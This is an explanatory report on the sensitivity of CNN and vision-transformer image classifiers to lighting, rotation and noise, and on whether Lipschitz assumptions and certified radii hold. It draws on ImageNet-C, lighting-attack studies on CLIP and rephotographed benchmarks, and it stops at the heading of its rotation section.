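# How sensitive CNN and vision-transformer image classifiers are to lighting, rotation and texture noise, and whether Lipschitz assumptions hold

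## What does it mean for a classifier to be sensitive, and what does a Lipschitz assumption claim?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled photographs. They do well on photographs that resemble their training set, but worse, sometimes far worse, when someone brightens the picture, turns it a few degrees or adds grain. A classifier is sensitive to a change if a small amount of that change makes a large difference to its output.

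Lipschitz continuity is the standard mathematical way to limit sensitivity. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The condition entered the study of image classifiers with the discovery of adversarial examples, which are tiny, deliberately chosen alterations to a picture that change a network's answer. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), one of the teams behind that discovery treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how much the chain could amplify a disturbance, and found that the bounds were very large. Many methods for making classifiers robust, or for proving that they are, have since relied on some version of the condition.

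### Images, scores and margins

The network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A photograph of the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and here each runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full intensity). Put in one list, these numbers form a vector x, which is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Brightening the photograph, rotating it or adding noise to it moves the point.

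The classifier computes a vector of scores F(x), or logits, from x, with one number per class, and picks the class with the highest score. Many networks then turn the scores into percentages with a function called softmax. The definitions here follow *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018), which leaves out softmax and uses the scores directly. The paper also contains an early version of the guarantee derived below.

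The margin is the lead of one class over its closest rival:

M(x) = F_y(x) − max F_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

If the top three scores are 7.1, 6.6 and 2.0, the margin of the winning class is 0.5. The margin cannot be negative when y is the predicted class, but when y is the correct class, a negative margin means the classifier made a mistake. The predicted label changes only where a margin reaches zero, so the margin shows how close the classifier came to changing its answer, which the label alone does not show.

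The two dominant designs for image classifiers are the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the vision transformer. A CNN slides small learned filters over the picture and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Later layers slide more filters over those records, so a unit deep in the network can depend on a wide region even though each step is local. The CNN tested most often is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026), a study of both designs trained with added noise, describes the CNN's emphasis on nearby pixels as a locality bias.

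A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and combines information from all of them through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the patches. The ViT-B/16 model that Wiemann and colleagues tested uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel picture yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and it represents each patch by 768 numbers. An important difference for Lipschitz questions is that attention weights depend on the picture even after training, whereas the multipliers in a CNN's convolutions are then fixed.

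### What researchers measure when they measure sensitivity

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 for training and 50,000 for testing (*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025). *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which contains the test photographs under 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. They include brightness, contrast and Gaussian noise (an independent random number added to every pixel value), but not plain rotation.

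The simplest measure of sensitivity is the accuracy that a classifier loses on such images. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same total for AlexNet, an older CNN used as the baseline. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. By that measure, ResNet-50 makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error first, their figures suggested that the ResNets lose more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does, and so are less robust. Whether ResNet-50 counts as "more sensitive" than AlexNet therefore depends on whether one means its total error on corrupted pictures or the accuracy it loses to corruption.

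Accuracy on a corrupted test set is an average over pictures and random draws of the corruption. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy, measured when an opponent can choose the most damaging perturbation of limited size for this particular classifier. A network can have respectable average accuracy but terrible worst-case accuracy.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a single photograph shifts sideways one pixel at a time, or rotates, tilts or brightens in small steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next, which they call the flip probability. Calculating it doesn't require the correct label, because it measures only consistency.

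All of these quantities describe results on the pictures tested, whereas a Lipschitz constant is attractive because it applies to every picture.

### Lipschitz constants, global and local

To speak of change "in proportion" one needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is the ℓ2 norm, ordinary straight-line length carried over to many dimensions:

‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²).

Another common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single value. It can differ greatly from the ℓ2 norm for the same edit, so a Lipschitz constant is meaningful only if the norm is specified. This report uses the ℓ2 norm unless otherwise noted.

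The score function F is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that satisfies this inequality for all inputs. The local Lipschitz constant at an image is the smallest L that satisfies it for inputs in a neighbourhood of that image. The local constant is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller.

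Whether a function is Lipschitz depends on the region considered. For example, x² has a Lipschitz constant of 2 on the interval from 0 to 1, because its slope there never exceeds 2. It has no global constant, because it gets steeper without limit over the whole number line.

Both constants describe slope. For a function with a single output, such as one score, the slope at a point is the gradient, the list of the function's rates of change with respect to each input value. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the smallest Lipschitz constant equals the greatest length the gradient reaches. This is because the output cannot change between x and x′ by more than the steepest slope along the line between them times the distance.

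A classifier has many outputs, so the Jacobian takes the gradient's place. This is the table of all the rates of change, for ImageNet one row per class and one column per pixel value, 1,000 by 150,528. Its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction of change in the input. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest Jacobian norm over the region in question. (Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, have kinks where no derivative exists. The kinks fill no volume, and a generalised gradient covers them.)

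Measured local sensitivity gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If we compute the Jacobian norm at a thousand images and take the largest value, the classifier may still be steeper at some input between them. A proof of robustness requires an upper bound, and Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that judging a network by its measured gradients had already given people a false sense of security.

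A Lipschitz bound cannot apply to the label itself unless the classifier gives every picture the same label. If two pictures on either side of a decision boundary, one labelled "pelican" and the other "toucan", are brought closer together, the distance between them shrinks towards zero but their labels still differ. The ratio of output change to input change therefore grows beyond any L. Brau and colleagues state that when they call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its score function is, and the literature generally uses the same shorthand.

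### From a slope limit to a guarantee

If we know the maximum rate at which a classifier's scores can change as its input changes, and the winning class's current lead, we can calculate a distance the input can move without eliminating that lead. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Let y be the winning class, j any rival, and δ a perturbation. The lead of y over j is the score vector multiplied by a vector with +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √(1² + 1²) = √2.
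2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths), the lead changes by at most √2 · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂.
3. By the Lipschitz condition, this is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

The label therefore survives every perturbation with √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ < M(x), that is, every perturbation shorter than

r = M(x) / (L√2).

This r is a certified radius, meaning that the prediction provably does not change within distance r of the image. The √2 comes from the worst case for a score change of a given size, in which the top score falls and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount a. The score vector then moves by a√2 while the lead shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times as much. Luo and colleagues derive the general factor for the ℓp norm, 2^(1−1/p), which is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞.

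For a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5 / 1.414, or about 0.35. If L were 100 instead, the radius would be 0.0035.

The radius in the formula depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it does the same to L, so the radius doesn't change.

The guarantee is also one-sided, because beyond r the label may or may not change. Part of the gap between r and the distance at which the label does change comes from overestimating L, which shrinks r in proportion. Tsuzuku and colleagues rank four distances from smallest to largest: the radius from a computed upper bound on L, the radius from the true global constant, the radius from the local constant, and the distance to the nearest picture that changes the label. (A local constant certifies nothing outside the neighbourhood for which it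 holds.) The gap also arises because the scores can change without changing the margin. If a brighter picture raised all 1,000 scores by the same amount, F would change a great deal but the margin would stay the same. For networks whose last layer is a plain weighted sum, Tsuzuku and colleagues recover part of this loss by using the difference between the weights of the two competing classes instead of a single constant for the whole score vector.

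A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction will stay the same within a given radius, but not that the prediction is correct. If a network classifies a pelican as a toucan, it will keep doing so inside the certified radius. The usual measure is therefore certified robust accuracy at a radius ε, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which it has a certified radius of at least ε. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network trained on heavily varied data may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A simple linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

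The method is appealing because, given L, computing the radius takes only one run of the network and a division. By contrast, deciding exactly whether a ReLU network gives the same answer throughout a given region is NP-complete, so the time any known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### How far do ordinary changes move a picture?

A radius of 0.35 is small compared with the distances that everyday changes can cover in 150,528 dimensions. Adding the same amount b to every pixel value moves the picture by b · √150,528, or about 388b. Brightening by 0.1, a visible but mild change, moves it 38.8. Brightening by one grey level (1/255), the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, moves it 1.52, which is more than four times the radius.

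Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also moves the picture a distance of about 38.8. The squared change averages 0.01 per value, so over 150,528 values the squares sum to about 1,505, and the square root of that is 38.8. Because there are so many values, the distance typically varies by less than 0.1 from one noise pattern to the next.

These calculations ignore clipping, which brings values below 0 or above 1 back into range and can only shorten the distance. The settings for ImageNet-C are public, and the software package YAMLE contains an adaptation of the original code. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise has standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38. Its brightness corruption adds 0.1 to 0.5 to the brightest of a pixel's three colour values and scales the other two to match, so the figures below are upper limits for any pixel that isn't grey.

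| Change to a 224 × 224 colour picture | ℓ2 distance | Margin needed to certify it if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten by one grey level (1/255) | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| Brighten by 0.1 | 38.8 | 54.9 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 38.8 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet-C Gaussian noise, severity 1 to 5 | 31.0 to 147 | 43.9 to 208 |
| ImageNet-C brightness, severity 1 to 5 | at most 38.8 to 194 | at most 54.9 to 274 |
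| Paint a black square of 22 × 22 pixels white | 38.1 | 53.9 |

A ball of radius 38.8 around a photograph contains the slightly brighter version of it. As the last row shows, the ball also contains every version in which a square patch about a tenth of the picture's width on each side is blanked out, wherever the patch is and whatever it hides. Certifying a classifier against mild brightening in this way therefore requires it to withstand all of those changes too.

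Every possible picture lies within 194 of a uniform mid-grey one, because no pixel value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.5. However good a classifier is, it gives the grey picture only one label, so any photograph with a different label must change label somewhere within that distance. The harshest brightness setting of ImageNet-C can move a picture just as far.

The distance produced by a given rotation or sideways shift depends on the picture. A one-pixel shift leaves a picture of a blank wall unchanged, but it turns every black value white and every white value black in a pattern of one-pixel-wide stripes. The distance for the stripes is 388, the greatest possible between two pictures of this size. Real photographs fall in between, depending on how much fine detail they hold.

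### Equal distance, unequal harm

Mild brightening and mild noise both move a picture by an ℓ2 distance of 38.8, but there is no reason to expect them to do equal damage. The best direct evidence comes from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They added wave patterns to the ImageNet test pictures, one spatial frequency at a time. Every pattern had an ℓ2 norm of 15.7 and was applied to each colour channel independently. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Its accuracy was 76.2% on clean pictures, and the patterns could bring it below 30%. The lowest-frequency pattern is a uniform shift that changes every value in a channel by 0.07, which is equivalent to a small lighting change, and it was among those that did little harm.

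The same network shows a similar pattern on ImageNet-C, scoring 69.8% under brightness changes and 44.9% under Gaussian noise. Averaged over the five severities, the distances are at most 116 for brightness and about 79 for noise. The comparison is rough because strong brightening pushes many pixels to their maximum value, which makes the true brightness distance smaller than 116.

Some lighting changes sharply reduce accuracy. In *NEO* (2025), a small vision transformer classified 70.4% of pictures correctly under the brightness corruption of ImageNet-C, 33.4% under Gaussian noise, and only 16.0% under the contrast corruption, which pulls every pixel towards the average. Contrast reduction does not move a picture unusually far from the original. For a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the ImageNet-C settings give distances of 58 to 92. But lowering the contrast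 shrinks the differences between pixels, whereas adding a constant to every pixel leaves them unchanged until clipping sets in.

A more general explanation uses the Jacobian. For a short step δ, the margin changes by approximately g · δ, where g is the margin's gradient, so the change depends on how far the step moves along g.

- The worst step of a given length points straight against g, and all of it counts.
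- Random noise points nowhere in particular. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 has a total length of 38.8, but its component along g is typically about 0.1. To this approximation the noise does as much to the margin as a worst-case step 388 times shorter.
- Uniform brightening by 0.1 changes the margin by 0.1 times the sum of all the entries of g. If positive and negative entries cancel, as they do for a filter that responds only to edges, the effect is close to nothing.

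The approximation holds only for short steps, and a distance of 38.8 is not short, so the figure of 388 is unreliable. The approximation still explains the pattern Brau and colleagues describe, in which adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless the disturbance is large. A Lipschitz constant is defined by the steepest direction. It limits how much brightening, rotation and noise can change the output, but that limit may be far above the change any of them causes.

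### Three claims under one name

In a paper, the assumption that "the classifier is Lipschitz" may mean any of three claims, which differ in strength. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

**A finite constant exists.** This is the weakest claim. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers satisfies it, except those that contain attention. The claim is therefore true of an ordinary CNN such as ResNet-50, but it is almost uninformative because L could be a million. For a vision transformer, the claim is false as usually stated. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so the slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Luo and colleagues add that layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, divides by the spread of a vector's entries and becomes arbitrarily steep as that spread approaches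 zero. Both statements concern an unbounded space of inputs, though, and pixel values stay between 0 and 1. A function can lack a constant on the whole space and still have one on a bounded part of it, as x² does.

A Lipschitz assumption can claim that the classifier's Lipschitz constant L has a known upper bound that is small enough to use. Certificates need this claim, because certifying a radius r at margin M requires an upper bound on L no greater than M/(r√2). Multiplying the constants of the individual layers takes little computation, but the resulting bound is typically so large that the certified radius is negligible. The alternative is to build the limit into the network, as in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose constant is at most 1 by design.

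Brau and colleagues show the contrast on a single picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on this picture, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. This implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 100 or so (10.2 divided by 0.07 and by √2). The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. Its margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, yet its prediction provably cannot change within a distance more than three times as large. Brightening a picture of this size by one grey level moves it a distance of 0.22, which is just inside the certified radius. One picture proves little about networks in general, but it shows that a network can have a large margin and a finite Lipschitz constant and still have almost no protection against small changes.

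One Lipschitz assumption is that the output varies smoothly with an angle or a brightness setting. It concerns the path of images produced by varying a transformation parameter t, such as the angle in degrees. The parameter slope is the rate at which the margin changes per unit of t. A limit on this slope is useful because nobody can test every angle, and testing alone can't rule out a label change between the tested angles. Suppose the margin is above 0.5 at every whole degree and never changes by more than 1 per degree. Every angle in the range is within half a degree of a tested one, so the margin stays positive and the label holds over the whole range.

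A global constant gives only a loose bound on the parameter slope. If the picture moves at most K units of pixel distance per unit of t, the margin changes by at most √2 · L · K per unit of t. For uniform brightening K is 388, so the bound allows even a 1-Lipschitz network to lose 54.9 points of margin when the picture brightens by 0.1. L also can't be inferred from smooth behaviour along the path of brightening, because a network may be nearly flat along that path and extremely steep in other directions. And even if a network has a small, known constant, its output can jump as the angle changes if the program that rotates the picture copies each pixel from its nearest neighbour, because pixel values then switch abruptly at certain angles.

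ImageNet-P records label flips along a sequence of frames, but these cannot show whether the smoothness claim holds either. A gradual drop in the margin from 0.01 to -0.01 flips the label, while a sudden drop from 9 to 4 between two frames does not. Testing the claim requires measuring the margin itself, in steps small enough to catch a jump.

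## How do the classifiers respond to changes in lighting?

Some lighting changes, such as a shorter exposure, alter every pixel of a photograph by the same simple formula. Large CNNs and vision transformers withstand the milder of these changes fairly well. Lighting that varies across the picture, such as a lamp shining on one side of a face, can cause more errors, particularly when someone searches for the most harmful arrangement of lamps.

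### Formulas for uniform changes

In each formula, x is a pixel value in colour channel k, and μ_k is the mean of that channel over the whole picture. The formula gives the new value before clipping.

| Change | New pixel value | Does standardising each picture undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | x + b | Yes |
| Dimming or brightening by a factor | a · x | Yes |
| Contrast | μ_k + c · (x − μ_k) | Yes |
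| Colour cast | a_k · x, with a different factor for each channel | Yes, channel by channel |
| Gamma | x^γ | No |

The contrast formula comes from YAMLE's version of the ImageNet-C code. A factor c of 0.2 reduces each pixel's difference from the mean to a fifth of its original size. Gamma changes the values between 0 and 1 but leaves 0 and 1 fixed. With γ = 0.5, a dark value of 0.04 rises to 0.20, while a light value of 0.81 rises only to 0.90.

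Real dimming resembles the second row more than the first. If a camera stores pixel values as roughly the light raised to the power of 1/2.2, halving the light reduces each value to about 73% of what it was. Differences between pixels shrink by the same factor, so dimming lowers contrast as well as brightness. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption is closer to the first row, and it only makes images brighter.

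### What normalisation cancels

Most classifiers normalise their input by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. For ImageNet models, both numbers usually come from the training set and are the same for every picture, so they cancel nothing. With a standard deviation of about 0.225, a brightness shift of 0.1 enters the network as a shift of 0.44. (A Lipschitz constant measured on normalised inputs therefore has to be multiplied by about 4.4 before it applies to pixel values between 0 and 1.)

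Standardising each picture by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ would work better. The picture ax + b has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ, so

(ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ,

and both a and b disappear, provided that a is positive and no pixel has hit the clipping limits. The drawback is that the picture's overall brightness and colour disappear too, and sometimes they are evidence. A leaf that has turned yellow all over may be a sick one.

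Networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in CNNs, computes each channel's mean and variance over a batch of pictures during training, but afterwards it normally uses stored averages of these values. It then applies the same multiplication and addition to a given channel for every picture, so it doesn't cancel lighting changes.

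Recomputing the statistics on the test pictures changes this. If a filter has weights w_i, its response to a brightened patch is

Σ w_i (x_i + b) = Σ w_i x_i + b Σ w_i.

The extra term is constant except near the image border, so subtracting the new channel mean removes it. This works only if every image in the batch has the same lighting change. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a study of networks that adapt during testing, points out that a single set of statistics fits a mixture of shifts poorly and that small batches give unreliable estimates.

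Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their statistics from a single picture rather than a batch, but neither fully cancels the effect of a lighting change. Group normalisation divides out a common scaling of the filter responses, but the offset b Σ w_i differs between filters, so subtracting one mean for a whole group of channels removes only part of it. In a typical vision transformer, each patch's vector also includes a fixed code for the patch's position. Lower contrast shrinks the part that describes the picture but not the position code, and layer normalisation cannot restore their relative sizes.

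### Scores under brightness and contrast changes

*Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) tested two CNNs and two vision transformers on ImageNet-C at severity 3, the middle setting. At this severity, the brightness corruption adds 0.3 to the brightness, the contrast corruption keeps 20% of the contrast, and an extra corruption doubles the colour saturation.

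| Classifier | Brightness | Contrast | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 69.6% | 46.0% | 71.4% |
| The same network, statistics recomputed on test batches | 72.1% | 64.1% | 73.8% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 75.4% | 69.8% | 76.9% |
| ViT-Base, pre-trained on a larger collection | 72.6% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| ViT-Base, trained on ImageNet alone | 64.9% | 66.7% | 67.9% |

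An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean pictures, so brightening lowered its accuracy by 6 or 7 points and the contrast cut lowered it by about 30. Both transformers did slightly better with contrast reduced to a fifth than with brightening. The models' training also differed, so these rows don't isolate the effect of design. Under Gaussian noise, the group-normalised ResNet-50 scored 54.5% and the batch-normalised one scored 27.6%, but the normalisation layers may not explain the whole gap.

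Contrast scores depend heavily on the severity of the corruption, which keeps 40% of the original contrast at severity 1, 30% at severity 2, 20% at severity 3, 10% at severity 4 and 5% at severity 5. A score such as the 16.0% for the small vision transformer in *NEO* can therefore be compared only with scores at the same severity.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) averaged their results over all five corruption severities. Multiplying their published error ratios by AlexNet's errors gives ResNet-50 an approximate accuracy of 68% under brightness changes and 39% under contrast loss, compared with 43.5% and 14.7% for AlexNet. Relative to clean images, brightness changes lowered accuracy by about 8 points for ResNet-50 and 13 for AlexNet. ResNet-50 was therefore less sensitive to brightening than AlexNet, although it was not less sensitive to corruption in general.

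ResNet-50's predictions were also relatively stable under brightness changes in video-like sequences. Its label changed from one frame to the next about 3% of the time, compared with about 7% for small rotations.

Results on specialised images are less reassuring. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a small CNN that identifies crop diseases with 99.57% accuracy on clean photographs. Brightening the photographs reduced accuracy to 90.21% at the mildest of the study's own five severity levels and 23.85% at the most severe. On average, brightening reduced accuracy more than noise, blur, compression or darkening did, possibly because it imitates the changes in leaf shade that partly indicate disease. But *From Code to Field* (2025), a study of mango leaves, found brightness to be the least damaging of 19 corruptions for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, while it ranked tenth for two other CNNs. The effect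 of brightness evidently depends on the network and its training as well as the subject of the images.

### Why contrast loss usually costs more than brightening

The gap between contrast and brightness comes partly from the choice of settings. ImageNet-C's mildest contrast setting removes 60% of the contrast, while its mildest brightness setting adds only 0.1 to brightness. Pixel distance does not explain the gap, as the previous section showed.

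Changes in brightness and contrast affect the filters differently. For example, a filter that subtracts the pixel on the left of an edge from the pixel on the right gives a response of 0.4 when the values are 0.3 and 0.7. Brightening both pixels by 0.2, to 0.5 and 0.9, leaves the response at 0.4, but cutting the contrast to 20% shrinks it to 0.08. If the network then subtracts a learned threshold of 0.1 and replaces negative results with zero, the original and brightened edges both give 0.3, but the low-contrast edge gives zero, so the later layers receive no signal from it.

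The label changes in this example because the threshold is fixed. If a network only multiplied, summed and set negative values to zero, with no added constants, dividing its input by five would divide every score by five and leave the label unchanged. Real networks have many added constants, including the stored averages in batch normalisation.

Mehrbod and colleagues' results fit this account. Recomputing the averages recovered about 60% of the accuracy that ResNet-50 lost when contrast was reduced, but only about 37% of what it lost to Gaussian noise, which obscures information as well as disturbing the averages.

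Reducing contrast also destroys some information. An 8-bit file stores 256 levels per channel, and at 5% contrast the whole range fits into about 13 of them, so surfaces that differed by a few levels usually become identical. Brightening destroys detail only where pixels reach the maximum value.

Both transformers in the table reversed the usual order. They normalise each image separately, which probably helps, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of their training.

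### Light that varies across the picture

Shifting or scaling every pixel value by the same amount cannot undo a shadow. In a simple model, the new value at position z is s(z) · x(z), where the shading s varies across the image, and standardising the whole image does not remove that variation. A shadow's border also creates an edge that is not part of any object, so a filter unaffected by uniform brightening will still respond to it.

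In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested such light on four CLIP models, all of which use vision transformers to process pictures. CLIP models are trained to match pictures with captions, and can classify a photograph by choosing the category name that matches it most closely.

The study's Illumination Transformation Attack describes light as a sum of point sources:

F(z) = Σ I_i · exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / (2r_i²)).

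Light source i has a position (x_i, y_i), an intensity I_i between 0.5 and 1, and a radius r_i between 10 and 50. Its light falls to 61% of the peak at distance r_i and to 14% at twice that distance. With three sources, 12 numbers describe the lighting. IC-Light, an image generator built for relighting, then redraws the photograph under that lighting.

Liu and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find harmful lighting. Each round tries 20 arrangements of lamps, ranks them by how little probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and draws the next 20 from arrangements near the most harmful ones. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, so it can test as many as 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. It penalizes arrangements that change the picture's general appearance too much or place the lamps on top of one another.

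The test set was 300 photographs of 30 kinds of object, with 80 possible labels.

| Classifier | Original light | Random lamps | Lamps found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

Random lamps, the average case here, lowered accuracy by 5 to 26 points. Lamps chosen by search lowered it by 14 to 51 points. The models also ranked differently in the two cases, with OpenCLIP doing better than OpenAI's model under random lamps and worse under chosen ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are somewhat more resistant. But Meta-CLIP and OpenAI's model have the same ViT-L/14 design, and random lamps lowered their accuracy by 17 and 26 points respectively, so size can't be the only factor.

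The search can miss the most harmful lighting, so true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the figures in the last column. Even the true worst case covers only the images that 12 lighting parameters can produce, far fewer than a Lipschitz certificate has to cover. Large accuracy losses under searched lighting show that a classifier's output changes steeply in directions that a lamp can produce, which matters more in practice than steepness in other directions.

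The random-lamp figures probably overstate the harm of everyday lighting. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate on a four-point scale how natural the pictures looked. The originals averaged 3.65, pictures under random lamps 2.24 to 2.56, and those under searched lamps 2.11 to 2.17. IC-Light redraws the whole scene, so some errors may come from damaged objects rather than altered light. Redrawing each photograph under its original lighting would help separate the two. An older attack that darkens part of the picture lowered the same models' accuracy by 3 to 16 points, and another that imitates natural light lowered it by at most 3.

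### Training a network to register the lighting

The usual remedy for sensitivity to lighting is to vary brightness and colour during training so that the network learns to ignore them. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a ResNet-50 to encode the lighting.

A virtual camera took ten pictures at each of 102,197 positions in a simulated house, one under default lighting and nine under other realistic light environments. The software traces light rays through the scene, so shadows and reflections changed while the objects stayed in place.

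Zhu and colleagues trained the network without object labels, using contrastive learning, which gives related pictures similar internal vectors and unrelated pictures different ones. They split each vector into two parts. Seven-eighths of it had to match for pictures of nearly the same view, whatever the light, and the remaining eighth had to match for pictures under the same light, whatever the view. The training objective was the sum of the losses for the two parts. They then froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

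On ImageNet, the split network reached 21.7% accuracy, against 20.2% for standard contrastive training. Letting the two parts overlap raised accuracy to 21.9%, while giving half of the vector to lighting lowered it to 19.4%. All these accuracies are low because the network was trained on a simulated house, so they are some evidence about the training signal but little evidence of how good a finished classifier would be.

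ExDark, a collection of about 12,000 photographs taken in poor light, is the more relevant test. Object recognition there improved only from 28.7% to 28.9%, well within the run-to-run variation. The content part of the vector did better alone, at 29.9%. Identification of the lighting type improved more clearly, from 50.1% to 52.8%. Zhu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across tasks, but on ExDark it was mainly in identifying the lighting.

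When simple edits to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma replaced ray-traced lighting, the split network's advantage shrank to about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. None of these tests relit the same photograph and measured how much the scores changed, so it is still unclear whether the method reduces sensitivity to lighting.

Another option is to correct the image before classifying it. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) reports that this correction raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9% under colour shifts and 4.1% under contrast shifts. Without the correction, CLIP therefore loses accuracy under colour casts, which ImageNet-C doesn't test.

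### Photographs taken under real lights

Digital edits to a finished photograph cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record, and darkening the file does not add the grain of a picture taken in the dark. That grain arises because light comes in discrete particles, so with a quarter of the light, random variation is twice as large relative to the signal. In dim light, automatic exposure also lengthens the shutter time or raises the sensor's gain, which removes much of the brightness change before the classifier receives the picture but may add blur or noise.

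Researchers have therefore begun to rephotograph ImageNet pictures. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, made by photographing 2,000 pictures on a screen with the room light on or off and at many exposure settings. Because a screen emits its own light, room light affects it less than it affects ordinary objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures, photographed under six lighting conditions.

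Prints bring problems of their own. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, took 20 of the source pictures, printed them again and photographed them with a lamp at five levels from 1% to 100% of its power. They varied the size of the print and the camera's zoom. These are the accuracies with automatic exposure, averaged over the light levels:

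| Classifier | ImageNet-ES-Diverse | New photographs, small print | New photographs, large print and zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 11.7% | 20.0% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-152 (CNN) | 9.0% | 33.7% | 84.7% |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 29.7% | 44.0% | 95.0% |
| DINOv2-g (transformer) | 53.3% | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 28.4% | 53.9% | 87.6% |

Changing only the print size and zoom moved the average by 34 points, so a low score on rephotographed pictures can reflect detail lost in the print as much as difficult lighting. Twenty pictures are too few to rank the models, but enough to cast doubt on whether the benchmark tests only lighting.

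Exposure mattered almost as much. With large prints and zoom, the 12 models averaged 87.6% accuracy under automatic exposure and 58.9% over a grid of 27 manual settings. So varying lamp power over a hundredfold range did limited harm when the camera adjusted its exposure to compensate, but much more harm under the manual settings.

Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (a dog, a frog and two cars) under reflected, frontal and back lighting. Average accuracy was 62.5% with automatic exposure. Picking the best of 288 manual exposures for each classifier, object and light raises the average to 97.9%. With 288 attempts, some correct answers will be luck, especially for the dog, where any of 118 breeds and related classes counted as correct.

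## How do the classifiers respond to rotation, and why are CNNs not protected by their design?

Unlike a change in lighting, tilting the camera moves almost every pixel. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 10° rotation about the centre moves the middle of each edge by about 20 pixels and each corner by about 28. Few photographs are perfectly level, so a classifier should cope with a few degrees of rotation, and on average both CNNs and vision transformers do. Both lose much more accuracy under larger rotations, or when someone picks the most damaging angle. Convolution gives CNNs surprisingly little protection.

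### Random and worst-case rotations

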